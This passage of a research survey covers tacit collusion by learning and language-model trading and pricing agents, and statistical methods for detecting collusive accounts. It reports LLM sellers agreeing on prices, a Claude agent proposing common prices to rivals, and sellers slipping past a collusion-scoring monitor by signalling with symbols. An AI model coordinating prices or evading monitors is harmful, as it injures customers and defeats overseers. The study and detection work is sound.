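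People have also restricted competition in markets without a proven agreement. According to Cartea and colleagues, economists found in 1994 that Nasdaq market makers were avoiding prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide. Many observers took this as evidence of tacit collusion. The finding helped bring about the switch to decimal prices, which didn't require anyone to settle first whether the market makers had agreed on anything.

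High profits alone cannot decide the matter. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, make this point about learning agents that sell power for four generators. Some of their simulations produced high profits together with signs of tacit collusion, while in others the profits were high but the case for collusion was weaker. They propose three tests:

- Force one agent to compete, and see whether the others respond by cutting its profit and later return to their old behaviour.
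- Train the agents again with little memory and little weight on future profits, and see whether they become more competitive.
- Check whether an agent could gain by deviating at first but would end up worse off once the others adjusted.

The experiments described above allow a rough comparison, although none of them used exactly these tests.

| | Traders, low noise | Traders, high noise | Market makers without memory |
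|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals punish a deviation | Yes | No | Impossible |
| Extra profit depends on memory or patience | Yes, on both | Hardly on patience | No |
| Deviating pays for one round | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the low-noise traders fit the usual idea of collusion, which requires rivals to enforce the outcome. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) applies the same standard to language-model traders.

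The two mechanisms may need different remedies. Limiting the agents' memory could stop them from punishing each other, but Dou and colleagues warn that it could make over-pruning worse. Having the agents experiment more should help with over-pruning, but might not break up a group that has learned to punish.

### Would it happen in a real market?

Training time is a serious practical objection. The simulations by Dou and colleagues needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle. At one round per second during American trading hours, this would take between three and a half and about 8,500 years. A real market would change long before most of these agents finished learning, and their early random orders would be expensive.

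Dou and colleagues reply that firms would not train such agents in live trading. Hedge funds often train their agents in simulated markets first, much as developers of driverless cars use virtual roads. One of their experiments takes at most six hours on 400 processor cores, so the computing required is no obstacle.

This answers the objection about time but creates another problem. In the experiments, the agents adjusted to each other as they learned in the same market. Agents from competing firms might instead train against different partners and first meet in live trading. A price that one agent treats as normal might then trigger the other's learned punishment, and their cautious trading could break down. Over-pruning is more likely to persist in live trading, since each agent can acquire that bias without adjusting to a particular rival.

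An agent that uses a table treats each of 46,500 cells separately, so it can't apply what it learns in one situation to another that is nearly identical. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, which can generalise between similar situations and may therefore need less experience. Researchers have begun to test such agents on trade execution, the task of splitting a large order over time to keep its cost down. *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution* (2026) links the agents' memory to better results than competition would produce. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) looks for punishment in the same kind of task. Collusion of this sort may therefore not be limited to agents that use tables, but these studies also used simulated markets.

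## Collusion among language-model agents

The Q-learning agents needed millions of rounds to learn to hold back. Language models can do so within a few hundred, since they need no training in the market itself. They can also write to each other if someone gives them a channel.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, ran the experiment that most later ones build on. Two copies of GPT-4 each set one firm's price for 300 rounds in the two-firm market that Lee and Park later used. The competitive price in that market is about 1.47 and the cartel price about 1.92. The agents saw each other's past prices but could not send messages. The experiment used two versions of the prompt, both of which asked for long-run profit without mentioning cooperation. Prices were above the competitive level with both versions, but lower with the one that pointed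 out that undercutting a rival usually sells more.

Each agent also wrote a plan for its next round. Fish and colleagues went back to earlier rounds, replaced the plan with a single sentence, and had the agent choose its price again. A sentence about avoiding a price war raised the price by 0.039 on average, and one about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The plans therefore influenced prices, although each change was less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and cartel prices. Agents also tended to charge less after their rival did, which looked like punishment. The study's 2026 version reports that its main results also hold for GPT-5.2.

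### Auctions in which agents can talk

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) used a setting closer to a financial market. In a double auction, buyers post bids and sellers post asking prices. Five buyers and five sellers, all language models, traded metal for 30 rounds, and each could trade one lot per round. A lot cost each seller $80 and was worth $100 to each buyer. The auction matched the highest bids with the lowest asks and set each trade's price at the average of the two. In the basic version, each seller could send one message per round to all the other sellers.

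The table shows the results. The last column is an estimate, found by dividing the sellers' total profit by their average margin over $80.

| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Lots sold (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages allowed | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| All sellers GPT-4.1 | $91.44 | $603 | 53 |
| Three GPT-4.1, two Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $89.37 | $638 | 68 |
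| All sellers Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $88.63 | $536 | 62 |
| Messages and oversight | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| Messages and pressure | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| Messages, oversight and pressure | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

When sellers could message each other, their private reasoning showed more signs of coordination, and their asking prices were higher and closer together. But they made less money, apparently because buyers often refused to pay those prices. The difference in profit could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for sessions without messages runs from $385 to $919. If five sellers had each sold one lot in every round at $90, they would have made $1,500 in total.

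The higher prices are also hard to interpret. Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price because it is halfway between the sellers' cost and the buyers' value. But with five lots for sale and five buyers, every lot could sell at any price between $80 and $100, so an average above $90 may only mean that the sellers bargained harder.

The choice of model mattered somewhat. GPT-4.1 sellers coordinated more, while Claude sellers more readily lowered their asking prices to make a sale. The mixed group had the highest average profit, but the intervals for all three groups overlap.

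In the oversight test, the sellers knew that another language model was reading their messages and scoring them for collusion. Once it gave the top score, they could send no more than five characters at a time. Some kept signalling with symbols such as a downward arrow, which could mean "lower your price", but coordination and prices fell.

Trade prices rose to about $96 when the company's chief executive warned each seller in a message that it would be decommissioned if it did not maintain healthy margins. Adding oversight hardly changed these prices. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that this may not have been collusion. Five sellers given the same warning might all hold out for high prices even if each ignored the others.

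The agents' messages are clearer evidence of collusion in *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, where three buyers and three sellers traded for eight rounds by sealed bids. The agents could use a chat channel, and their instructions were to maximise profit and did not suggest coordinating. Sellers agreed on minimum prices and took turns to win. "Let's set all asks at 63 next cycle," one wrote to another. When sellers could not write to each other, some made deals with buyers instead. Claude Opus 4, as a seller, repeatedly agreed with a buyer that it would ask 40 and the buyer would bid 64, so that they would trade at 52.

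OpenAI's o3 model read the game logs and scored each agent's conduct for illegality on a ten-point scale. The share of games with a score of at least 7 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. These figures reflect o3's assessment of the conversations and don't measure how much the agreements raised prices. The prompt also described each agent as "solely" an execution algorithm, with another system handling risk checks, which may have made the models less cautious.

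Agents have made similar proposals in a simulated vending business. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a February 2026 report by the testing company Andon Labs, in which Claude Opus 4.6 suggested common prices to rival agents and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked".

### When the agents differ

In most of these experiments, the competitors were copies of one model. Real firms may use different models, or give their models different goals or data. Three studies from 2026 tested whether such differences prevent high prices, and their results conflict.

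In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested four inexpensive models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash, in a market with four firms. Lee ran each combination 20 times, for 200 rounds each time. The competitive price was 1.33 and the cartel price 2.05. When all four firms used the same model, the collusion index averaged 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT. The GPT index was negative because the firms' average price, 2.62, was so high that customers stayed away, not because the firms competed hard.

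The next table compares each mixed market with the average of its models' same-model markets.

| Models in the market | Collusion index, mixed | Average of same-model markets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 |
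| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 |

Gemini always opened at 3.00, above the other models' average opening price, and its price usually stopped falling while still high. Its partners then settled near that price. Lee concludes that the effect of mixing models depends on which ones are combined. The pattern is plausible, but the evidence for most individual pairs is weak after correcting for the number of comparisons. The result for all four models together is the most reliable.

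Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that several kinds of differences between agents did lower prices. They mostly used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 in the two-firm market. Two agents told to value future profit settled on a price of 1.80, about 22% above the competitive price. The gap fell to 10% when one agent cared only about the current round, and to 7% when one could not see the other's prices. When the model faced a Q-learning agent, the gap was 2% or 8%, depending on whether that agent kept learning. Pairing the model with a smaller version of itself made almost no difference.

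Theory predicts the first two effects. A firm that ignores the future has no reason to fear punishment, and a firm that cannot see its rival's prices may not notice a price cut that it would otherwise punish.

Keppo and colleagues also conclude that collusion breaks down as the number of sellers grows, but they compare every market with the competitive price for two sellers, even though the competitive price falls as sellers are added. The last column below instead uses the competitive price that their demand model gives for each number of sellers.

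| Sellers | Average price | Reported gap | Gap with the matching benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 15% |

Five sellers never settled on a common price, but even their lowest price averaged about 15% above the competitive level at the end. Having more sellers still helped customers, though less than the reported figures suggest.

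In a check with GPT-5-mini, differences between the agents lowered prices but brought profits closer to those of a cartel. Two patient agents charged 2.31 on average. The average fell to 2.00 when one agent was impatient and to 2.09 when one lacked data, which Keppo and colleagues count as weaker collusion. But 2.31 is well above the cartel price and loses many customers. If both firms charged the average price, the collusion index would be about 0.14 for the patient pair, 0.96 for the pair with one impatient agent and 0.83 for the pair with unequal data.

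Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, varied what the agents see and how they set prices. In their main market the cheapest seller gets every customer, so the competitive price is close to cost. Agents kept prices high when they saw the full list of past prices, including their rival's, and chose a new price each round. Prices fell towards the competitive level when agents saw summaries of past results and chose a set of probabilities for different prices every 25 or 50 rounds.

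To find out which change mattered, the researchers altered one feature at a time in a market with less extreme competition. Asking the agents for probabilities instead of a single price left prices high. Hiding the rival's prices or summarising the history lowered prices most, although results varied widely over the five runs of each version. The agents discussed the rival in 96% to 99% of their notes when they had full histories and could see its prices, compared with 3% to 6% when they had only summaries and could not see its prices.

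Keppo and colleagues and Bichler and colleagues agree that hiding a rival's prices makes high prices harder to sustain. Keppo and colleagues also suggest that regulators could encourage firms to use different algorithms. But Bichler and colleagues found that one agent may hold a high price while a different kind of agent repeatedly undercuts it, which can keep both prices above cost. One language model also competed against a simple rule that raised its price after every sale and lowered it otherwise. The model matched the rule's price, and both prices reached the maximum within 21 rounds.

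The studies also differ on which agent profits. In Lee's markets with Gemini and DeepSeek, Gemini kept its price high, at about 1.85, while DeepSeek charged 1.79 and earned more. In a typical run by Keppo and colleagues, the larger model also led, but then priced slightly below the smaller one. An investigator therefore cannot assume that the agent that raised the price gained most from it.

### Forcing one agent to break ranks

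The studies of mixed markets measured prices and profits, which cannot show what would happen if an agent broke ranks. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Hieu Tran and Hong Yu test this directly. Their method works as follows:

1. Pause a running market and copy it, including each agent's history and notes and the random numbers that will affect later rounds.
2. In the copy, force one agent to deviate for a single round, for example by cutting its price by 10%. Leave the original alone.
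3. Let both markets continue and compare the rival's next action in the two versions.
4. Add up the deviating agent's profit over the next few rounds in each version to see whether the deviation paid.

Suppose both firms charge 1.81, and one lowers its price to 1.63 in the forced cut. If the rival charges 1.81 in the next round of the original and 1.63 in the copy, it has matched the whole cut, and its response is 1. If it charges 1.81 in both, its response is 0.

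Even a firm that cares only about current profit lowers its price when a rival does, because it would otherwise lose too many customers. A price cut in response to a rival's is therefore not necessarily punishment. In this market, such a firm matches between 29% and 44% of the rival's cut. Tran and Yu count a response as enforcement only if it is larger than that and the rival's original cut is unprofitable. In trading, the corresponding baseline is zero.

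The test was checked on agents known to punish price cuts. Language models instructed to punish cuts did so, and the test detected it. Q-learning agents in the pricing market responded to a cut with one 1.3 times as large, which made the original cut unprofitable.

The table gives some of the main results, including the first of several training runs for the trained language models in the pricing market. The collusion index is based on profit. Responses in pricing are per unit of the price cut, and responses in trading measure how much more the rival orders per unit of the asset's value.

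| Market | Agents | Collusion index | Rival's response | Does deviating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing | Q-learning | 0.86 | 1.30 | No |
| Pricing | Qwen3-0.6B, trained with copies of itself | 0.10 | 0.00 | Unclear |
| Pricing | Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a rival that copies its price | 0.96 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Pricing | Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a rival that cheats | 0.96 | 1.00 | No |
| Pricing | GPT-5.2, prompted only | 0.27 | 1.01 | Unclear |
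| Trading | Q-learning | 0.46 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Trading | Q-learning, low noise | 0.28 | 0.41 | Yes |
| Trading | Qwen3-0.6B, trained with copies of itself | 1.23 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Trading | GPT-5.5, prompted only | −0.78 | 0.02 | Unclear |

Nine of the pricing agents were prompted only, meaning that the model received instructions but no extra training for the market. Of these, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not clearly above the competitive level. None of the prompted-only traders punished a deviation unless told to. They also earned no more than they would under competition, so they had no collusive profits to protect.

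### How three kinds of agent can earn similar profits

The two pricing agents with an index of 0.96 behave almost identically until someone cuts a price. Both were trained from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, using reinforcement learning. In each training step, the model plays several versions of the same session, and actions that did better than the average across those versions become more likely.

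One agent trained against a rival that copied its last price. If the agent cut its price, the rival did the same a round later, so the agent learned to keep its price high. It never had to punish a price cut, because the rival never cut first. When two copies of the agent met, both charged about 2.00 and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. Either copy would have profited from a 10% cut, since the other would have ignored it, but the retaliation they met in training had taught them not to cut.

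The other agent trained against a rival that undercut it in about half the rounds, unless a costly price war stopped the undercutting for a while, and it learned to match each cut. Two copies of this agent also charged about 2.00 and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit, but now a 10% cut lost money because the other copy lowered its price too. Matching cuts therefore enforced the high price, even though the agent had learned it only as a defense against undercutting.

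This enforcement is weak. Cuts of up to 5% were still profitable, because a price of 2.00 is above the cartel price and a small cut brings in customers even if the rival matches it. Only four of nine training runs produced pairs that enforced high prices against a 10% cut. In two others, the copies undercut each other in a price war.

A third kind of agent follows a fixed habit. Qwen3-0.6B traders trained with copies of themselves learned to order exactly the value shown in their prompt. In the earlier Kyle-market example, each competing trader orders 0.71 times the asset's value and each cartel member 0.53 times, so ordering 1.00 times the value is more aggressive than competition. If the noise orders become twice as large, price impact halves and both figures double, to 1.41 and 1.06, so the same order is slightly more cautious than a cartel's. In this second market, the traders earned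 1.15 times the competitive profit, about as much as a cartel would. They ignored every deviation and traded the same way when alone in the market.

Tran and Yu tested seven prompted pricing agents by multiplying every price by ten. This is like switching from dollars to dimes, so it should not affect a firm that understands its market. But it changed the collusion index of six of the agents, which seem to have anchored on the numbers in the prompt.

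Training also failed to teach the model to start a price war in any of the nine runs, though doing so would have deterred the cheating rival and earned more than matching its cuts. The model tried it only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses to cheating, too rarely for training to reinforce it. When Tran and Yu forced a price war in one response out of ten, the model learned the strategy but used it mostly in situations like those in training. Q-learning agents, which try every price, learned it in 49 of 50 runs, with 30 times as much experience.

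The three routes to collusion need different remedies. Hiding rivals' prices could weaken enforcement, because an agent cannot match a price cut it does not see, but it would not change a fixed habit. Two agents deterred by the threat of retaliation might stop cooperating as soon as one cut its price and the other did not retaliate.

### What happens to the earlier claims

Fish and colleagues had two kinds of evidence that their agents punished rivals or feared punishment. The first was that an agent's price was linked to its rival's previous price. Tran and Yu found the same kind of link in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, even when it was instructed to consider only the current round. An agent with that instruction has no reason to punish its rival, so the link cannot establish that agents punish each other. The second was the experiment with replaced plans. It still shows that writing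 about price wars can raise an agent's price, but the agent may be avoiding a price war that its rival would never start.

An agent's mention of price wars or retaliation does not reliably indicate that it will retaliate. GPT-5.2 mentioned them in 46% of its responses and did retaliate, while open models mentioned them in up to 16% of responses and did not. A check that reviews each agent separately could accept "I am keeping my price stable to avoid a price war" from all of them, because the reason is consistent with the price.

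Lee's markets also show signs that high prices can survive without enforcement. After the first 30 rounds, Gemini cut its price only 22% of the time when a rival had just undercut it. In four of the 20 Gemini-only markets, every firm stayed at its opening price of 3.00 and earned less than half the competitive profit, yet the agents described this as a stable cooperative outcome.

The new test supports part of what Dou and colleagues found about trading by Q-learning agents. At ordinary noise levels, the agents traded cautiously, but when one deviated, its rivals did not respond and the deviation was profitable. The cause was again over-pruning, which disappeared when the agents could also learn from the results other orders would have produced.

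The evidence is less clear on the price triggers that Dou and colleagues found in low-noise markets. In Tran and Yu's low-noise test, the rival responded, but too weakly to make the deviation unprofitable. This casts doubt on how general the earlier result is but does not overturn it, because small differences in how the market maker sets prices can determine whether prices allow a rival to detect a deviation. The test can also miss agents that respond only to large or repeated deviations.

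### From pricing goods to trading securities

The pricing experiments probably overstate the risk of tacit collusion among share traders, because these traders usually cannot see which rival stopped colluding. Hiding the rival's prices lowered prices in two studies, and trading on an exchange hides even more information.

Market makers are a closer match to the pricing agents. They compete by posting prices, often against a few regular rivals, and can see at least the best prices on offer. A market-making agent deciding whether to undercut the best price faces much the same choice as a pricing agent. However, Colliard and colleagues used Q-learning agents to test rival market makers that risk trading with someone better informed, and none of the language-model studies described here tested that situation.

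The two auction experiments look more like exchanges, but they had at most ten traders and no outsiders who could step in when the sellers held out for a high price. They also depended on a channel that competing firms would not normally give their agents, though agents that share an owner might well have one. The auctions are therefore more informative about several accounts under one owner than about rival firms.

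The most direct evidence comes from trading experiments by Tran and Yu, in which language models with no instruction to punish did not enforce collusion, even when they could message each other. Traders running on Qwen3-8B proposed acting together in about 80% of their messages, but none made a threat or responded when another deviated.

That result applies to a simple market with one asset and no order book. In the main runs, the market maker used a fixed pricing rule and could not adjust it in response to a cartel. The trained models were small, and GPT-5.5 was the most advanced model tested as a trader. Tran and Yu did not test agents with tools or leading models from other developers, and they warn against treating their findings as evidence that deployed trading systems are safe. Only someone with a copy of the agents and a realistic copy of the market could run their test on a deployed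 system.

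## What comparing order flow across agents adds

Comparing order flows requires only a record of which account ordered what and when, not a copy of the agents or their market. In the earlier example, the correlation across agents distinguished three worlds that checking each agent separately could not.

### From a list of orders to a group of accounts

Wang, Zhou and Guan (2011), in *Detecting Collusive Cliques in Futures Markets Based on Trading Behaviors*, developed a simple method for the Shanghai Futures Exchange:

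1. Cut the trading day into one-minute intervals.
2. For each account, add up the order flow in each interval, which gives a series of net volumes.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two series for every pair of accounts.
4. Link two accounts if their correlation is above 0.90.
5. Repeat this for several days, keep the links that appear on at least two of them, and read off the connected groups.

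The method uses orders instead of completed trades because an order shows what an investor wanted to do, even if nobody took the other side. Wang and colleagues illustrate the method with the net orders of two investors.

| Minute | Investor 1 | Investor 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | −3 | −2 | 6 |
| 8 | 4 | 7 | 28 |
| 10 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 2 | 8 |

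The correlation is the average product minus the product of the averages, divided by the product of the two standard deviations. Here it is (8 − 0 × 2) / (2.76 × 3.03), or 0.96. The table leaves out the eight minutes in which neither investor placed an order. Counting them as zeros would lower the correlation to 0.85, and the method would no longer link the pair.

The length of the interval matters too. Two accounts that follow the same plan rarely place orders in the same second, so very short intervals hide the connection. For one pair of investors, the correlation rose as the intervals grew longer and levelled off at about 60 seconds. In much longer intervals, an account's purchases and sales could cancel out.

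A connected group can include accounts that have little in common. If accounts A and B have a correlation of 0.90, and so do B and C, the correlation between A and C could be as low as 0.62. This was a minor problem in Shanghai, where every account was directly linked to every other in 16 of the 18 groups.

### Seventeen of eighteen groups

Wang and colleagues applied the method to 1.9 million orders from 66,861 investors, who traded copper, fuel oil and natural rubber futures over nine days in September 2008. They left out any account with orders in fewer than 15 intervals on a given day, which removed about 90% of the series.

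The researchers then compared the 18 suspect groups with the exchange's surveillance records and asked its experts to judge them. These checks confirmed 17 of the groups. In most groups, the members were obviously connected, for example by family, company or neighbourhood, and in some a single person controlled the accounts. The exchange piloted a tool based on the method.

This is some of the best evidence that comparing order flows works in a real market, because the confirmation came from records the method had not used. However, Wang and colleagues did not measure how many groups the method missed, and they acknowledge that even a confirmed group may not have committed a crime. For example, members of a family might make similar trades because one of them advises the others.

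The method also discards negative correlations, on the assumption that colluding investors trade alike. It would therefore detect agents A and B when they trade on the same side, but miss them when they wash trade by taking opposite sides.

### Half a million pairs

Some accounts will trade alike by chance, and a larger market will have more of these chance matches. A thousand accounts form 499,500 pairs, so a test that wrongly flags 5% of unrelated pairs would produce about 25,000 false alarms.

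An American trading day has 390 minutes. If those minutes are independent, the correlation between two unrelated accounts varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√390, or 0.05. A 5% test therefore flags correlations beyond about 0.10 in either direction. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% among all the pairs, so each pair has a one-in-ten-million chance of a false alarm. This raises the threshold to about 5.3 standard deviations, or a correlation of 0.27, and keeps the chance of any false link to at most 5%.

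A higher threshold misses more schemes. If two accounts had a true correlation of 0.20, the corrected test would flag them on only about one day in twelve. With a full week of data, the threshold falls to about 0.12, and the test would almost certainly flag them.

The Shanghai method does not formally correct for the number of comparisons, but its two-day rule also limits false matches. If volumes followed a normal distribution, two unrelated accounts with 15 intervals to compare would have a correlation above 0.90 about once in 400,000 comparisons. Natural rubber averaged 1,123 eligible accounts a day, or about 630,000 pairs, so one or two pairs could match by chance each day. The same pair is very unlikely to do so twice in nine days.

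These calculations assume that an account's orders in one minute are unrelated to its orders in the next. An agent that splits a large purchase over an hour breaks this assumption, and two unrelated agents doing so at the same time appear to move together for the whole hour. If each agent's flow has a correlation of 0.8 with its own flow a minute earlier, the threshold of 0.27 rises to about 0.58.

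Honest accounts may also be genuinely correlated. In *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 24 days of auctions in which firms bid to have their blocks added to the Ethereum blockchain. They estimate that a test would need a threshold between 0.50 and 0.81 to flag only 5% of the honest pairs among the 39 bidders. That is 20 to 32 times the threshold needed if honest bidders were correlated only by chance. More data reduces chance correlations but not genuine ones.

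### Investors who trade on the same days

A household and a pension fund are hard to compare by trading volume because their trades differ so much in size. Tumminello, Lillo and colleagues (2011), in *Identification of clusters of investors from their real trading activity*, therefore recorded only whether each investor was mainly buying, mainly selling or doing both equally on a given day. Using trades in Nokia shares from 1998 to 2003, they built a "statistically validated network", which linked two investors if their trading matched on more days than chance would explain.

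Suppose A and B each buy on 10 days out of the same 100. By chance, they would share one buying day on average, and the probability of sharing five or more is about 1 in 1,500. Five shared days would be convincing if A and B were the only pair tested. But Tumminello and colleagues ran about 583 million tests, comparing each pair of 11,385 active investors on nine combinations of buying, selling and balanced days. With a Bonferroni correction, they required a probability below 1 in 58 billion. A and B would have to share all ten buying days to meet that threshold.

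Even so, 36,664 pairs of investors passed. More than half matched in both buying and selling. A more lenient correction, which controls the false discovery rate (the expected share of false links among those it keeps), left 330,404 pairs.

Tumminello and colleagues checked which types of investor made up the resulting groups. Some groups contained unusually many public bodies and non-profit institutions, and others unusually many financial firms. They did not look for abuse, and similar strategies would explain much of what they found. Passing even a very strict test therefore shows only that a match is not due to chance.

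Links between investors who took opposite sides were rare, with 12 under the strict correction and 2,662 (0.8%) under the lenient one. The researchers removed these links before forming groups, but they would be worth keeping in a search for wash trades, because ordinary strategies seem to produce so few. Daily data would still miss two accounts that passed shares back and forth within a day, because both would count as balanced.

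Mazzarisi, Ravagnani and colleagues worked with Italy's market regulator, Consob, on using such networks to find insider rings. They looked for small groups of investors who all traded in the profitable direction before price-sensitive news. Their case study covered Italian shares around takeover bids (Mazzarisi and Ravagnani, 2024).

Shuffling the traders' names is one way to allow for shared news. Jaeger, Yeung and Lambiotte (*Needles in a haystack*, 2025) did this with 2.9 million trades that American executives, directors and large shareholders reported between 2014 and 2024. They matched each trade by one insider with the nearest trade in the same direction by a colleague. A match scored 1 on the same day, 6/7 one day apart, and so on down to 0 after a week. They linked two insiders with enough trades to compare if their average score was above 0.8.

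This produced 7,007 links. Jaeger and colleagues then kept the date and direction of every trade but shuffled the names within each company and quarter. The shuffled records contained about 1,450 links on average, roughly a fifth of the original number. Shuffling should have made little difference if insiders were only reacting to the same company news.

But shuffling names cannot expose a scheme that includes every agent in a market. Swapping names among people who always trade together changes nothing, so one group of 40 insiders, apparently most of them from one family, was still there after every shuffle.

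Jaeger and colleagues present the method as a way to choose whom to investigate, since it cannot separate illegal trading from lawful responses to the same events. Their evidence that it finds misconduct is limited. They report that the insider with the most unusual set of links had faced prosecution for insider trading, but the case they describe is a civil class action.

### Accounts that follow each other

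Agents in a scheme may act one after another. Lead-lag correlation accounts for the delay by comparing agent A's order flow in one interval with agent B's a fixed time later. If B always copies A after five minutes, the correlation between their order flows in the same interval may be near zero, while the correlation with a five-minute delay is 1.

Challet, Chicheportiche and colleagues (2016), in *Statistically validated lead-lag networks and inventory prediction in the foreign exchange market*, looked for such delays among the currency-trading clients of a large bank and of the Swiss broker Swissquote. They grouped clients who traded together, then compared whether each group was buying, selling or neutral in one hour with what every group did in the next. At Swissquote, for example, one group regularly sold euros for dollars in the hour after another group had sold them.

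Challet and colleagues checked that the links were real by testing whether they persisted and whether the groups' past trades helped predict whether clients as a whole would buy or sell in the next hour. The links persisted at both firms, but the predictions worked only at Swissquote. They did not compare the links with cases of abuse. Two honest strategies that use the same prices but react at different speeds would produce the same pattern.

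### Models of the whole market

A hidden Markov model assumes that a series of observations depends on an unseen state that changes over time. For example, buyers might be eager, neutral or reluctant, and the model infers which from their orders. A coupled model covers several series and lets the state of each one influence the next states of the others.

*Adaptive Anomaly Detection of Coupled Activity Sequences* (Ou, Cao and Zhang, 2009) applied this idea to a stock exchange. It modelled all buy orders, all sell orders and all completed trades as three coupled series. The trained models calculated how probable each new day's activity was and flagged the least probable days. In 388 days of data, they matched the exchange's own surveillance alerts better than models that treated the series separately. Because each series combined all traders, the coupled models could identify a suspicious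 day but not the accounts responsible.

In *Coupled Behavior Analysis for Capturing Coupling Relationships in Group-based Market Manipulations* (2012), Song, Cao and colleagues argued that combining the traders loses useful information, so they linked individual orders and trades instead. About 33 days in the test had surveillance alerts. When each method flagged 45 days, the new method caught about 17 of the alert days and the older coupled model caught about 13. Splitting investors into small groups by trading volume and modelling each group separately worked less well than combining everyone, but it worked better once the researchers also merged similar groups step by step.

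The alerts are a poor standard for judging either method. Song and colleagues say the software that produced them raised many false alarms. A model that found manipulation the software had missed would also have received a lower score.

Some newer methods learn from confirmed cases. Imhof, Viklund and Huber (2025), in *Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks*, trained a model on links between bidders for contracts and tested it on markets it had not seen. Its average accuracy was 91% in a test with eight markets and 84% with twelve. This suggests signs of collusion can carry over from one market to another, but nobody appears to have a similar collection of confirmed schemes by AI trading agents.

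*Modal Logical Neural Networks for Financial AI* (2026) takes another approach by giving the model a rule that one trader's fake orders go with another trader's profit. The model found the right two traders in a simulation. But the simulated market had only five traders, and with so few possible links, the result gives little idea of how well the method would work with a thousand accounts.

### What each scheme looks like

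The table applies these methods to the schemes described earlier. The correlations come from simplified examples.

| Scheme | Order flows | Cross-agent correlation | What else to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wash trading, two accounts | Always opposite | −1 | Whether the accounts trade with each other |
| Wash trading, 20 accounts | Opposite, with changing partners | About −0.05 | Whether the group's orders cancel out |
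| Pump scheme | Purchases in turn, then a joint sale | About 0.5, at several delays | Who bought before the promotion |
| Tacit collusion in the Kyle market | Same side, smaller orders | 1, with or without collusion | Order size relative to the news, and responses to a deviation |

Wash trading becomes harder to detect from correlations as more accounts take part. In the three-account ring, each pair has a correlation of −0.5 if every trade falls in its own interval. With 20 accounts and a random pair for every trade, the correlation is about −0.05, far too weak to pass the threshold of 0.27. If trades go all the way around the ring within a minute, each account's net order is zero, so there is nothing to correlate.

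An investigator can learn more from the group's total order flow by dividing its variance by the sum of the accounts' separate variances. For a group of 20 accounts, this ratio is 0 if they trade only with each other, about 1 if their trading is unrelated, and 20 if they all trade identically. But the investigator must first choose a group, and a thousand accounts contain about 166 million groups of three. The trade graph searches described earlier can narrow the choice.

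Two measurements from Polymarket suggest how much a search limited to pairs of accounts can miss. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) looked only for accounts that traded with themselves or quickly reversed a trade with the same partner. Across 600 markets, the median share of suspicious trading was 0.97%, which it presents as a lower bound. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) used the scoring method of Sirolly and colleagues, which is not limited to pairs, and flagged 13.8% of the contracts traded in its markets. The two studies covered different markets, so trading within larger groups may explain only part of the gap.

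A pump scheme mixes delayed and simultaneous trades. Suppose A buys 100 shares in minute 1, B buys 100 in minute 3 and C buys 100 in minute 5, and all three sell in minute 8. The correlation between A and B is 0.5, because only their sales coincide. Shifting B's orders two minutes earlier makes their purchases coincide instead of their sales, and the correlation is again 0.5. An investigator who does not know the delay might try every shift of up to ten minutes in either direction. Running these 21 tests per pair raises the threshold from 0.27 to about 0.30.

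A pump that happens only once is harder still, because two orders per account are too few for a reliable test. It may help to start from the promotion and look for accounts that bought before it and sold together afterwards, as Mazzarisi and colleagues did with takeover bids. When account records are unavailable, price and volume data can still show that a pump is under way. *Fraud Detection in Cryptocurrency Markets with Spatio-Temporal Graph Neural Networks* (2026) inferred links between tokens from such data and detected known pumps from 2017 to 2021 better than methods without those links. An investigator would still have to find the organiser, because this approach identifies only the token.

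Some pump schemes produce opposite flows, as Joseph Taub's helper and winner accounts did. The Shanghai method would have discarded this negative correlation.

In the Kyle market, the correlation between two traders' orders cannot distinguish tacit collusion from competition. Both traders respond to the same value, so their orders have a correlation of 1 in either case. Colluding only multiplies every order by three quarters, which does not change the correlation.

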